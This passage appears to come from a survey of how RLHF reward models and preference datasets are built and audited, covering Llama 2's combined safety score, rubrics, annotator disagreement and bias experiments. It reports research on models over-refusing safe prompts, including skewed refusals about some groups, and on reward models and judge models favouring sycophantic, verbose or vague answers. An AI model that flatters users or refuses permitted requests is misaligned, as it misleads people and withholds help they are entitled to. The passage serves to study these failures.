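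The safety reward model also learned from more than Meta's criterion. Its training data included Anthropic's harmlessness pairs, which crowdworkers had judged by their own idea of harm, and about 10% helpfulness data. Meta found that the helpfulness data especially improved accuracy on pairs where both responses were safe.

Meta used the grades to set a margin, which it subtracted from the score gap in the Bradley-Terry loss. It tried two sets of margins for the four grades. The larger set was 3, 2, 1 and 0, and the smaller was 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. With the larger margins, the helpfulness model's accuracy rose from 79.1% to 80.7% on pairs with a significantly better response and fell from 54.5% to 54.3% on pairs with a negligible difference. The margins also pushed scores towards two extremes. The size of a score gap therefore depends partly on the numbers Meta assigned to grades such as "better"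 and "slightly better".

#### Combining the two scores

Reinforcement learning needs a single reward, so Meta combined the scores with a rule. It first passed each raw score through the logistic function, which gives a number between 0 and 1. The combined score is then

- the safety score, if Meta had tagged the prompt as likely to produce unsafe responses, or if the safety score is below 0.15
- the helpfulness score, in all other cases.

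Meta then converted the result back to a raw score, standardised it and subtracted the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model.

Two examples from *Llama 2* show how much the tag can change the combined score. An explanation of how Ponzi schemes work scored 0.21 for safety and 0.98 for helpfulness. If Meta had tagged the prompt, the combined score would be 0.21. Otherwise it would be 0.98, because 0.21 is above the threshold. A refusal to help someone sell cars that don't run scored 0.95 for safety and 0.20 for helpfulness, so its combined score would be 0.95 with a tag and 0.20 without one.

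The threshold uses the safety score as an absolute measure, but the comparison loss depends only on differences between the raw scores of responses to the same prompt. The threshold of 0.15 corresponds to a raw score of −1.73, so a response with a safety score of 0.10, or a raw score of −2.2, falls below it. Adding 2 to the raw scores of all responses to the prompt would leave every comparison unchanged but raise this response's safety score to 0.45, which passes the threshold.

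However, Meta probably did not train the safety model on comparisons alone. An appendix describes an additional loss that teaches the model to separate safe responses from unsafe ones. With this loss, 90.4% of unsafe responses had a raw score below zero, compared with 73.0% without it. Average accuracy on Meta's safety pairs rose from 63.7% to 64.5%. The final safety model has the same reported accuracy of 64.5%, which suggests that it was trained with the additional loss. Safe and unsafe labels would then determine where its zero lies, much as annotators' rejections determine Rho and Lee's zero. The increase in unsafe responses scored below zero is hard to interpret, though, because lowering every score would also produce an increase, and *Llama 2* does not report how many safe responses fell below zero.

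Meta checked the 0.15 threshold on its safety test set. Of the responses below it, 89% were unsafe (the precision), and it caught 55% of all unsafe responses (the recall). But the threshold affects only untagged prompts, since tagged prompts use the safety score anyway. The test prompts were written to provoke unsafe responses, so such responses are common in the test set. In Meta's safety data as a whole, the shares above imply that about 44% of responses were unsafe. If the test set is similar, the threshold also catches about 5% of safe responses. If only 1% of responses to untagged prompts are unsafe, and the threshold still catches the same shares of unsafe and safe responses, only about 9% of the responses below it would be unsafe. Those shares might also change, because untagged prompts may have different offsets.

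The rule creates another problem when two responses to an untagged prompt fall on different sides of the threshold. One gets its safety score and the other its helpfulness score, but these scores come from different models and have no common scale. An unsafe response that scores 0.14 for safety would rank above a safe but unhelpful one that scores 0.10 for helpfulness. Adding a constant to all of a model's scores for a prompt causes no problem in ordinary reinforcement learning, but here it can change which response ranks higher.

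Some evidence suggests that the scores were meaningful as absolute measures. Three annotators rated each response in a set on a seven-point scale, and average reward model scores agreed well with these ratings. Meta concluded that it could use the scores to judge single responses despite the pairwise training. This supports comparing two language models by their average scores, but an average can be accurate even when many individual scores fall on the wrong side of a threshold.

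### Rating attributes separately

Annotators for NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets rate five attributes of each response separately. Helpfulness is the overall usefulness of the response to the prompt. Correctness is whether it includes the relevant facts without errors, and coherence is whether it is clear and consistent. Complexity is the depth of knowledge needed to write it, and verbosity is the amount of detail relative to what the prompt asks for.

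The last two attributes, length and complexity, describe a response without judging it. A short, simple answer to a simple question should get low marks for both, even though it may be perfect. Marking them separately lets researchers check whether helpfulness marks correlate with them, but it cannot prevent annotators from finding long answers more helpful.

A reward model trained on all five attributes outputs five numbers, so a developer who wants one score has to choose how to weight them. Wang and colleagues avoided this by training another model on helpfulness alone, and it scored slightly higher on RewardBench. Annotators for the later HelpSteer2 preferences also had to explain each choice in writing. Unlike a bare label, these explanations give researchers some evidence of which criterion an annotator used.

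A reward model's scores can reflect a quality that the annotation instructions don't name. Harmlessness is not one of the five attributes, but the model trained on helpfulness alone chose correctly in 94.6% of RewardBench's safety pairs, which compare a refusal of an unsafe request with a response that complies. NVIDIA's annotators may have considered it unhelpful to comply with unsafe requests. The behaviour may also come from the base model, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, which Meta had already trained for safety and which judged 82.8% of the pairs correctly without further training.

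### Written principles, rules and rubrics

Developers have to write down more of the criterion when a language model does the labelling, because human annotators can fill gaps in an instruction with common sense. *Constitutional AI*, which Anthropic published in December 2022, used human labels for helpfulness and a language model's labels for harmlessness. For each pair of responses, the researchers drew a principle at random from a short written list and asked the language model which response satisfied it better. They then used the model's probabilities as labels to train the reward model. The principles were public and easy to change but still broad, so much of the interpretation moved from crowdworkers to the language model.

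OpenAI's *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024) divided the criterion into smaller parts. Researchers first decided what kind of response each type of request should get, such as full compliance or a brief refusal. A language model then judged whether simple statements about each response were true, such as that it contains an apology or lectures the user. The researchers added a weighted sum of these judgments to the score from a reward model trained for helpfulness. The developer can see each part of the safety reward, but the weights still determine how much an unnecessary lecture lowers it compared with a missing apology.

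Rubrics apply the same idea to quality in general. A rubric can score a response on its own, so its scores do not have the arbitrary offset of scores learned from comparisons. A response that meets eight of ten equally weighted criteria scores 0.8. However, one prompt's criteria may be more demanding than another's, so responses to different prompts can both score 0.8 without being equally good.

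Companies also publish broader documents about how their models should behave. Anthropic uses its January 2026 constitution to train Claude. According to the company, Claude also uses the document to produce training data, including rankings of responses. OpenAI introduced its Model Spec in 2024 as guidelines for researchers and for the data labellers who help create RLHF data. In the 2025 version, OpenAI says it trains its models to follow the document's principles.

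#### A fixed order of criteria

A reward model for legal questions provides an example of a complete rule. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) gave four language models 100 expert-written questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria, each with ten passages from a legal handbook. One passage contained the answer in half of the cases, and when none did, the right response was to say so. The researchers selected the other passages in three ways, which brought the total to 2,400 responses.

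A language model, GPT-OSS-120B, then labelled each response on four criteria:

1. Answer behaviour: whether the response attempts an answer, abstains for lack of evidence, or is unusable.
2. Faithfulness: whether the passages fully support it, partly support it, do not support it, or contradict it.
3. Correctness: whether it agrees with the experts' reference answer.
4. Completeness: whether it includes the rule, condition or exception needed to justify its conclusion.

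If the passages contain the answer, the first criterion on which two responses differ determines which one is preferred. If they don't, only answer behaviour counts, and abstaining is preferred to attempting an answer. The researchers discarded ties, which left 1,220 pairs from 3,600 comparisons.

Anyone with the labels can reproduce every choice. When the researchers repeated the labelling with other language models as judges, 91.7% of the pairs kept the same winner and only 1.2% were reversed. This consistency doesn't show that the criteria are in the right order. Suppose one response reaches the correct legal conclusion but includes a minor claim that the passages don't support, while another draws only on the passages but reaches the wrong conclusion. The second response wins because faithfulness comes before correctness. A developer may have good reasons to insist on evidence, but a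 client who relied on the answer might prefer the opposite order.

The order also ignores the size of a difference, so a small advantage in faithfulness outweighs any advantage in completeness. A weighted rubric would let a large advantage on one criterion make up for a small disadvantage on another. Even an exact rule does not control every difference between the two responses. In this dataset, chosen and rejected responses also differed systematically in length, and the resulting reward models judged legal answers much better when the researchers balanced the lengths.

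### One pair under three instructions

In an invented example, a user asks what happens if they mix bleach with an acidic toilet cleaner. One response refuses to discuss mixing chemicals. The other warns that the mixture releases toxic chlorine gas, and tells anyone who has already mixed them to get into fresh air and call for medical advice.

| Instruction | Response likely to be marked as chosen | Reason |
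|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's red-team task: pick the more harmful response, which then counts as rejected | Uncertain, perhaps the refusal | The explanation mentions how a toxic gas forms, but the refusal leaves the user in danger |
| InstructGPT's training labels: put helpfulness first | The explanation | It answers the question |
| Llama 2's safety guidelines: deal with danger, explain risks, add information | The explanation | It does all three, while the refusal does none of them |

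Under the red-team instruction, the preferred response depends on whether the annotator imagines a malicious user or a careless one. The other two instructions lead to the same choice here, but for different reasons. If the user had asked how to make chlorine gas as a weapon, InstructGPT's training priority could favour a working recipe, while Llama 2's guidelines would favour a response that withheld it. A reward model therefore cannot learn from the label on the cleaning question alone which of these criteria the annotator applied.

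A reward model's scores are harder to interpret when its training data combines datasets labeled under different instructions. Llama 2's safety reward model was trained on pairs from both Anthropic and Meta, so annotators could have preferred a refusal in one pair and a safety explanation in a very similar one. The instructions affect the labels but aren't part of the model's input. Siththaranjan and colleagues call this hidden context, and the model's scores have to average over it.

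### Open and detailed instructions

Bai and colleagues hoped that open instructions would capture the "wisdom of the crowd" and produce more varied data. Workers' judgments can then reflect concerns that a guideline's author did not think of. But open instructions give a developer little control, and they produce a broad range of views only if a broad range of people do the work. The researchers selected workers for the quality and variety of their writing, and when they first did so, about 20 workers supplied roughly 80% of the data. The resulting score partly reflects what those few people meant by "helpful".

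Detailed instructions should make labels more consistent, and the available figures are compatible with that. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers on about 63% of pairs, while InstructGPT's training annotators agreed with one another on about 73%. These figures do not isolate the effect of the instructions, because they compare different groups of people on different tasks. OpenAI also selected its training annotators partly for agreeing with the researchers' rankings, but this does not obviously explain the difference, since a separate group of annotators who had not taken the screening test agreed with one another 77% of the time.

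Annotators can understand an instruction, such as a rule about "slightly less truthful" outputs, and still apply it differently. In a voluntary survey of InstructGPT annotators, all 19 respondents said the instructions made clear what they were supposed to do, yet the training annotators disagreed on more than a quarter of comparisons.

The greater risk of detailed instructions is that annotators agree because the author has already decided the answer. Meta decided that a safe response always beats an unsafe one, and Franzone and colleagues decided that faithfulness always beats correctness. A reward model that predicts such labels accurately has learned the author's priorities, and we can't tell from high agreement whether users share them. But people can at least criticize a written priority, whereas annotators given open instructions make the same kinds of trade-off without recording them.

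Annotators may also fail to follow their instructions. In its advanced instructions, Anthropic warned workers that the assistant often invented websites and told them to be very suspicious of any link. Bai and colleagues still found that workers often preferred responses with links that did not work.

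## Audits of the preference data

Researchers have examined preference pairs to find out what annotators rewarded, since the instructions are evidence only of what the developer wanted them to reward. They have read some pairs by hand and analysed many more with language models.

### Chosen responses that are not good

In 2022 Anthropic released the preference pairs that Bai and colleagues had collected, usually called the helpful and harmless dataset. By the time Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) audited it in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, other researchers had cited it more than 1,000 times and trained over 200 models on it. The harmless part comes from the red-team conversations and makes up about 27% of the data. In this part, crowdworkers picked the more harmful response in each pair, and the other response was labeled as chosen.

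The auditors read 400 of these conversations to work out a set of categories, then applied the categories to about 4,200 more, a random tenth of the harmless part. They looked only at the chosen response.

| Category | What the chosen response does | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | Refuses for safety reasons, or explains why the request is harmful | 11.8% |
| Unhelpful | Fails to answer: produces nonsense, repeats the question, misunderstands it or asks for more information | 44.5% |
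| Harmful | Complies with the harmful request, or expresses harmful opinions about a minority | 43.7% |

Nearly nine out of ten chosen responses were therefore not ones a developer would want a model to copy. A preferred response can be a bad one even when no one has made a labeling mistake. If one response explains how to break into a house and the other does so in more detail, a worker who follows the instructions perfectly still marks one of them as less harmful. The label is correct as a comparison, but it doesn't show whether the chosen response is acceptable. Chehbouni and colleagues call this an "illusion of choice". The proofs about prompt offsets reach a similar conclusion from the Bradley-Terry loss, but here the information is missing before training starts. Researchers can identify pairs in which both responses are unsafe from Meta's separate safety labels, but not from Anthropic's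 comparisons.

The exact shares are less certain than the principle. The auditors did the labelling themselves and labelled each conversation only once, so nobody knows how often a second reader would have agreed. Some of the responses labelled "unhelpful" may have been sensible requests for clarification, but even if half of them were acceptable, about two thirds of the chosen responses would still be bad. The dataset dates from 2022, when models produced nonsense far more often than they do now, so recent datasets probably contain fewer such failures.

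*Adaptive Batch-Wise Sample Scheduling for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) provides a rough check. It used a language model to review 2,000 random pairs from the whole dataset, and the model flagged 9.7% as harmful. The hand labels would imply about 12% if the helpful part contained no harmful chosen responses. The model marked the order of the responses as wrong in only 0.9% of pairs, but it could see which response was chosen and may have been influenced by the label.

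Chehbouni and colleagues also trained three small language models on the data. After training on the helpful part alone, GPT-2 Large refused 0.1% of both the safe and the unsafe prompts in a test of excessive caution. After training on both parts, it refused 61% of the unsafe prompts and 34% of the safe ones. Part of this apparent gain in safety came from failures to answer, because the researchers detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", and the model often apologised for not understanding the question, much like the chosen responses it had learned from. It also refused 92% of safe prompts about African Americans but 20% of those about older people. The models were first trained to imitate the chosen responses directly, so a reward model trained on the same pairs may not have the same faults.

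A rejected response can still be good. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 people in Malaysia to judge responses one at a time as acceptable or not. Three people judged the responses to each prompt, and 79% of the 107 prompts had more than one response that at least two of the three accepted. For example, the year of Malaysia's independence can be given as 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed. The researchers attribute the result to coexisting cultural perspectives, but the 79% figure doesn't establish this. Participants accepted 65% of all responses, and random acceptance at that rate would have produced more than one acceptable response for about 80% of prompts. The figure does show that choosing a single winner for each prompt would have hidden many acceptable alternatives. The prompts were deliberately about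 contested values, so the share for ordinary requests could be quite different.

### Measurable and expressed preferences

Reading preference data by hand is slow and finds mainly what the readers set out to look for. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that discovers the relevant qualities from the data. The paper distinguishes a dataset's measurable preferences (the ways its paired responses differ) from its expressed preferences (the differences that predict which response annotators choose). If both responses in every pair are formal, the dataset cannot show whether annotators prefer formality.

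The method has three steps:

1. **Finding features.** An embedding model turns each response into a vector of 1,536 numbers, and the researchers subtract one response's vector from the other's. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild its input from a few active features, then describes each difference with about four of 32 available features. A feature is positive if response A has more of some quality and negative if response B does. This step does not use the annotators' choices.
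2. **Naming them.** GPT-5 reads five pairs with large values for a feature and describes what distinguishes the responses. It does this five times with different examples. A smaller model then applies each description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers keep the description that best matches the feature's values. They drop the feature if the match is not statistically significant. On average, about 20 of the 32 features survive.
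3. **Estimating their effect.** For each feature, the researchers fit

P(A chosen) = σ(α + β × feature + γ × difference in word count).

They report the effect as a change in win rate, which is how much more often the model predicts that response A wins when A has more of the feature than when it has less, with the difference in length held fixed. Without this control, features that merely accompany long responses would appear important in datasets where annotators favour length.

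Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets: LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), Anthropic's helpful and harmless data, PRISM, Community Alignment, PKU-SafeRLHF, the Tulu 3 mixture and a set of Reddit comments ranked by votes. They first removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding questions, because embeddings are unlikely to capture correctness. The results therefore do not show how much annotators value a correct answer.

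The preferences a dataset can measure depend heavily on where its responses come from. PRISM and Community Alignment gave annotators the same instruction, to start conversations about values. PRISM drew its responses from 21 language models, and they differ mainly in style and in whether they engage with a topic such as abortion. Community Alignment asked one model for four responses with diverse values. Those responses are similar in style but differ in content, such as whether they discuss the environment or social justice. A developer can check how the responses differ before paying for any labels.

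The expressed preferences include the following.

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate (points) | Share of pairs with the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 | 45% |
| Anthropic | Engages with violent or illegal requests | −14 | 9% |
| Anthropic | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 | 23% |
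| PRISM | Won't give personal opinions on controversial topics | −14 | 20% |
| PRISM | Asserts definitive opinions | −8 | 23% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 | 13% |
| Reddit | Uses slang or informal language | +7 | 10% |

The datasets conflict most sharply over refusals. In the LMArena pairs where the refusal feature is strongest, one response declines a toxic or sexual request and the other complies, and users almost always vote for the one that complies. Anthropic's data favour refusal. LMArena's users had typed requests that they presumably wanted fulfilled, while Anthropic's crowdworkers were identifying harm. A reward model trained on both datasets would receive opposite labels for similar pairs.

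The effect of tone also reverses between datasets. When a language model checked several datasets for the same features, flippant jokes raised a response's win rate in the Reddit and LMArena data and lowered it in Anthropic's.

Movva and colleagues tested how well these features predict the choices by comparing them with a reward model fine-tuned from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. They used the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a predictor gives response A a higher probability of winning in a pair that A won than in a pair that A lost. Guessing scores 0.5. Across five datasets, the features averaged 0.672 and the reward model 0.766. On average, the features recovered 67% of the reward model's gain over chance.

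That average covers a wide range, from 93% on LMArena to 30% on Anthropic's data. A few nameable qualities predict LMArena votes on subjective questions almost as well as a full reward model. For Anthropic's data, most of what the reward model learned remains unexplained. This may be because the features describe only the responses, so they cannot represent whether a response suits its prompt. Adding information about how prompt and response interact improved predictions more on Anthropic's data than on average, but it closed only a small part of the gap.

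### Compressing preferences into principles

Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) try to summarise a dataset as a short list of principles that would reproduce its choices. They call the method *Inverse Constitutional AI* because it works from choices to principles. A language model reads each pair with its label and proposes principles that could explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". The researchers group similar proposals and keep one from each group. The language model then applies each remaining principle to the pairs, and the principles with the largest surplus of right answers over wrong ones form the final list. The researchers test the list by having a language model use it to label pairs that were not used to produce it.

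The most informative test used human choices with every label reversed. From 65 such pairs, GPT-4o derived principles that let it match 66% of the reversed labels on new pairs, compared with 27% when it picked the response it judged better without them. The principles therefore contained information from the labels, not just GPT-4o's own preferences. With the original labels, the principles brought no improvement because GPT-4o already shared most of those preferences.

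The researchers then looked for undesirable principles in about 13,000 choices from three datasets. The rule "select the response that is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" applied to 97% of pairs in both Chatbot Arena and PRISM, but it predicted only 57% to 58% of those choices. A preference for numbered lists applied to only 18% of pairs in PRISM but predicted 72% of the choices among them.

In *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025) asked GPT-4o to explain 18,319 choices from Chatbot Arena. It gave 4,469 distinct reasons, and 21 broad categories cover more than 89% of them. The most common categories were clarity (48% of choices), thoroughness (39%) and accuracy (29%). This coverage does not measure how well the categories predict choices. Conciseness is also among the most common categories, and knowing that people value both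 conciseness and thoroughness does not tell us which response will win. In a check with 50 people, raters selected GPT-4o's reason more than 70% of the time. But they were explaining other people's choices after learning which response had won, so the check measures whether a reason is plausible.

Different methods also find different principles. Movva and colleagues compared the ten strongest features from their method with ten from Inverse Constitutional AI on each of five datasets. In total, 43 of their 50 features significantly predicted choices, compared with 28 of 50 for the older method, which missed the preference against refusals in the LMArena data. Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that several lists of principles may fit the same data equally well.

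### Prediction and cause

A feature can predict choices without causing them. Movva and colleagues control for length, but not for everything else that accompanies a feature. For example, if stronger models use more headings, headings would predict LMArena users' votes even if those users were rewarding better content.

The 34-point penalty for sustainability in Community Alignment probably reflects annotators' dislike of irrelevant advice. Three quarters of them described their politics as centre or left, so hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation. In one pair, a user asked for stylish outfits for a formal event, and the rejected response recommended renting or buying second-hand for the sake of the planet. A reward model could nevertheless learn to penalise any mention of sustainability, even when a user asks how to cut a household's emissions.

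A correlation in preference data can matter to a developer even if it reveals little about the annotators. When Movva and colleagues reversed the labels of the 1,000 LMArena pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest, a reward model trained on the data improved from 8.9% to 46.2% on the safety section of RewardBench 2, where guessing gives 25%. Its other results did not clearly change. The labels on those pairs had therefore affected what the reward model learned, regardless of why people voted as they did.

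Some evidence suggests that the features also resemble annotators' reasons. Some Community Alignment annotators explained their choices in writing, and 60% of 5,000 explanations mentioned at least one of the pair's active features, compared with 33% for randomly selected inactive ones. But people can be wrong about their own reasons, so showing that a feature caused a choice would require changing one quality of a response while keeping the rest the same.

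### How far annotators agree

Published agreement rates vary widely, partly because researchers measure agreement at different stages. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) had three new people judge each of 1,000 pairs from the helpful part of Anthropic's dataset. Agreement was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The new choices matched the original labels 59% of the time, close to the 63% that Bai and colleagues had reported. Participants had to move a mouse over blurred text to read it, and their mouse movements showed that they often skipped the ends of responses, especially those they rejected, so an error in a response's last paragraph may not affect the label.

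At the high end of agreement, NVIDIA's *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reports a weighted kappa of 0.89, but only after outlying judgments and the samples with the most disagreement were removed. *TaP* (2025) reports nearly 80% agreement on 300 pairs and gives the usual range as 60% to 75%.

The option of a tie also matters, because a dataset without ties cannot record disagreement about whether one response is better at all. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five people judged 120 pairs with an alpha of 0.47, after the researchers had excluded a sixth who agreed less with the rest. In 63% of the conflicting judgments, one person declared a tie and the other picked a winner. When both picked a winner, they agreed well, with a mean kappa of 0.68.

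#### Noise or a difference of values

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) disputes the usual assumption in reward modelling that disagreement is random error around a shared judgment. In two datasets with several labels per pair, annotators preferred different responses in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. These figures leave out cases where nobody had more than a slight preference. The researchers then read samples of the contested pairs and assigned causes, often more than one per pair.

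| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Most of these causes are matters of taste or interpretation. But the researchers inferred them from the responses without asking the annotators. Two responses nearly always differ in length, so researchers can nearly always cite length to explain a choice, even a careless one.

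Following the same annotators across many pairs gives firmer evidence of whether their disagreements are random errors. Movva and colleagues did this with the Community Alignment dataset and found that annotators disagreed most over whether responses should use lists or paragraphs. Most preferred lists, but an estimated 18% consistently preferred paragraphs, which random error would not produce.

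Asking the same person twice directly measures the noise in their judgments. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their judgments after three days and preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 74% when they had first called a response much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. The sample is small, so the margin of error is at least ten points. Two people with identical tastes and this much inconsistency would agree with each other only about 68% of the time. An agreement rate of 63% between annotators is therefore weak evidence that their values differ.

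Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that an annotator may have no stable preference. In the PRISM dataset, they found 683 cases in which one person had scored two nearly identical exchanges. The two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 20% of these cases. One annotator gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, when the same person rated prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, 29% of the ratings differed by more than 15 points.

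Removing the least consistent annotators from PluriHarms changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts, because consistent annotators gave higher harm ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that the inconsistency is biased towards leniency. However, an annotator who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, which could produce the same pattern. Ghafouri and colleagues also point out that consistency checks miss differences in what annotators are measuring. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive, yet both can be perfectly consistent.

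Some labels look like errors. In *RLTHF* (2025), a reward model trained on all the labels in Anthropic's dataset still disagreed with 25% of them. Reversing those labels before training a language model on the data raised its win rate against its starting model from 51.0% to 55.7%. But the improvement doesn't show whether the reversed labels were mistakes or the preferences of a minority that the reward model had not learned.

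A reward model should give smaller score gaps to pairs of responses that annotators disagree about, whatever the cause of the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues found that standard training largely fails to produce these smaller gaps. A model trained on HelpSteer2's combined ratings scored the two responses 1.57 points apart on average when annotators agreed on a winner, and 1.34 points apart when they strongly preferred different responses. Even when most annotators had called the pair a tie, the average gap was 0.86 points. Training on every annotator's label separately did not solve the problem, so a large score gap from a model trained either way is poor evidence that people agree.

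## Controlled experiments on trained reward models

Experiments that change only one quality of a response are easier to run on a reward model than on an annotator, because a reward model can score thousands of edited responses consistently, while annotators get tired and change their minds. Researchers can also vary the reward model itself by training different base models on the same preference pairs.

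### Rewriting a response twice

A simple way to test whether a reward model favours positive sentiment is to subtract the average score of negative responses from that of positive ones. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, explain why this can mislead. If the negative responses also contain more typos, the difference includes the penalty for typos, and it could be large even for a reward model that ignores sentiment. The quantity of interest is the average treatment effect,

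average of [r(x, A with the quality) − r(x, A without it)],

where the two versions of A are otherwise identical.

Pairs of responses that differ in only one quality rarely exist, so researchers ask a language model to rewrite a response and change only that quality. Language models do not follow this instruction perfectly. GPT-4o, for example, nearly always corrects typos, whatever else it has to change. RATE therefore uses a second rewrite to reverse the requested change and compares the two rewrites, since GPT-4o will have corrected the typos in both.

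The researchers tested this by measuring the effect of starting a film review with a vowel, which should not matter. They added typos only to the reviews that started with one. One of these, beginning "It wsa great to see", scored −7.6. GPT-4o's first rewrite began "Great to see", had no typos and scored −5.6. The second began "It was great to see" and also scored −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would make starting with a vowel appear to lower the score by 2.0 points, but comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect, zero. As the researchers added more typos, RATE's estimate across the whole set stayed near zero, while the estimates from single rewrites and from simple averages moved further from it.

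Reber and colleagues prove that the method gives unbiased estimates under two assumptions. First, the accidental changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, so GPT-4o must be as likely to fix typos when it makes a review positive as when it makes one negative. Second, these changes must add the same amount to the score whether or not the response has the quality being tested.

When the researchers applied RATE to released reward models, the effects of length, complexity and helpfulness were much smaller than estimates from simple averages, and the effect of sentiment was larger. They conclude that much of the reported bias towards length may come from how others measured it. But length is difficult to test with this method because GPT-4o cannot lengthen a response without adding something, and the result depends on whether it adds useful detail or padding. GPT-4o may also make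 different mistakes when lengthening than when shortening, which would violate the first assumption.

### Five features of model-written text

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used double rewriting to compare reward models with people. They chose five features that are common in text written by language models:

- length
- structure, mainly the use of lists
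- jargon
- sycophancy, or agreeing with the user's opinion
- vagueness, meaning many general statements in place of a few specific ones.

GPT-4o wrote 100 pairs of responses for each feature. The prompts for length, structure and jargon were questions from Chatbot Arena. The sycophancy prompts expressed an opinion, such as that modern art is lazy, and the vagueness prompts asked about research on language processing. Three people judged each pair. The researchers then scored the pairs with four reward models trained on Skywork v0.2, a public collection of about 77,000 preference pairs.

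On average, the reward models disagreed with the majority of the three people on 39.4% of pairs. They scored the longer response higher in 60% of the length pairs, while people preferred it in 34%. For jargon, the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%, so the reward models did not favour jargon overall but penalised it much less than people did. They disagreed with people on over 50% of the jargon pairs, compared with the roughly 48% expected if their choices had been unrelated to people's. Disagreement was also over 50% on the vagueness pairs.

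Structure was the exception. Reward models and people both preferred the structured response in roughly nine pairs out of ten, and they disagreed on only 12.6%. A preference for lists may still be undesirable, but in this case the reward models had learned it accurately. (The appendix gives the wrong instruction for removing structure: it asks GPT-4o to remove agreeable language. This is probably a copying mistake, but it leaves some doubt about what the structure pairs contained.)

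For sycophancy, the reward models preferred the agreeable response slightly less often than people did, but disagreed with people on 40.6% of pairs. Three general language models acting as judges chose the agreeable response much more often, in about 75% to 85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people.

Some of this disagreement comes from noise in the human judgments. Bharadwaj and colleagues score agreement among the three judges as 1 for a unanimous vote and 2/3 for a two-to-one vote, so judges choosing at random would average 75%. Agreement was 71.9% for length and 74.1% for sycophancy. The majority verdict on any one of those pairs therefore means little, and even a perfect reward model would often disagree with it. The overall rates are more trustworthy because they average over many votes. Agreement was highest for vagueness, at 85.7%, but the researchers judged those pairs themselves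 and knew what they were testing.

#### From training data to scores

The researchers also correlated the amount of each feature with the choices on the edited pairs. The average correlation was +0.36 for a reward model's choices and −0.12 for people's, so the reward model tended to favour the features, while people slightly disliked them.

The training data explain part of this. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from Skywork, when only one response was structured, it was chosen 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, it was chosen 54.4% of the time. Audits of preference data find many such features that predict annotators' choices, and these experiments show that reward models respond to some of them. Reward models can also respond to a feature more strongly than the data justify. A feature that only slightly improves predictions in ordinary pairs, where many other things differ, can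 decide the outcome when two responses are otherwise similar.

Not all of the Skywork labels are human preferences, although Bharadwaj and colleagues describe them that way. In one part of the collection, for example, an instruction-tuned model wrote the chosen responses and a base model wrote the rejected ones. These labels favor the instruction-tuned model's style, whether or not people prefer it.

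### Reactions to refusals

A refusal differs from an answer in many ways, so studying its effect requires changing more than one feature. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared whole styles of response. For each prompt, GPT-4o wrote a direct refusal, a refusal with an explanation, a redirection to a safer topic, a partial answer and a full answer. The partial answer gives general information without usable details, with no mention that anything was withheld.

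In the user study, 480 people rated eight responses each, 3,840 in total. The prompts looked harmless, but the researchers gave each participant a good or bad motive to imagine. A request for classic jokes, for example, might come from a humorist compiling a book or from someone who wants to adapt the jokes to offend people. Participants liked full answers best, whatever the motive, and partial answers second best. Partial answers lowered ratings of qualities such as helpfulness and satisfaction by less than half as much as direct refusals did.

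The researchers then had five released reward models and GPT-4o score the same five styles. Many scored partial answers lower than any other alternative to a full answer, and several ranked direct refusals first when the prompt stated a malicious motive. On a second set of prompts that looked harmful, two reward models ranked full answers first regardless of the motive, while the others ranked them lower.

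When the researchers added a malicious motive to a harmless-looking prompt, most reward models switched from favouring full and partial answers to favouring direct and explained refusals. The motive had far less effect on participants' reactions.

Users' preferences are a poor standard here, since participants also preferred full answers to malicious requests. A low score for partial answers may be reasonable. The paper defines them as responses that appear cooperative but are deliberately vague or incomplete, so a user who does not notice the omission may rely on an answer that lacks something important. The participants were also role-playing a single exchange and had nothing at stake if information was missing.

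The result also limits what we can conclude about vagueness, because reward models apparently treat some kinds of vague answers differently from others. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that reward models often favoured vague answers that touched on many aspects of a question. Zheng and colleagues found that they often penalised partial answers, which avoided the thing the user had asked for.

### Explanations that predict what an edit will do

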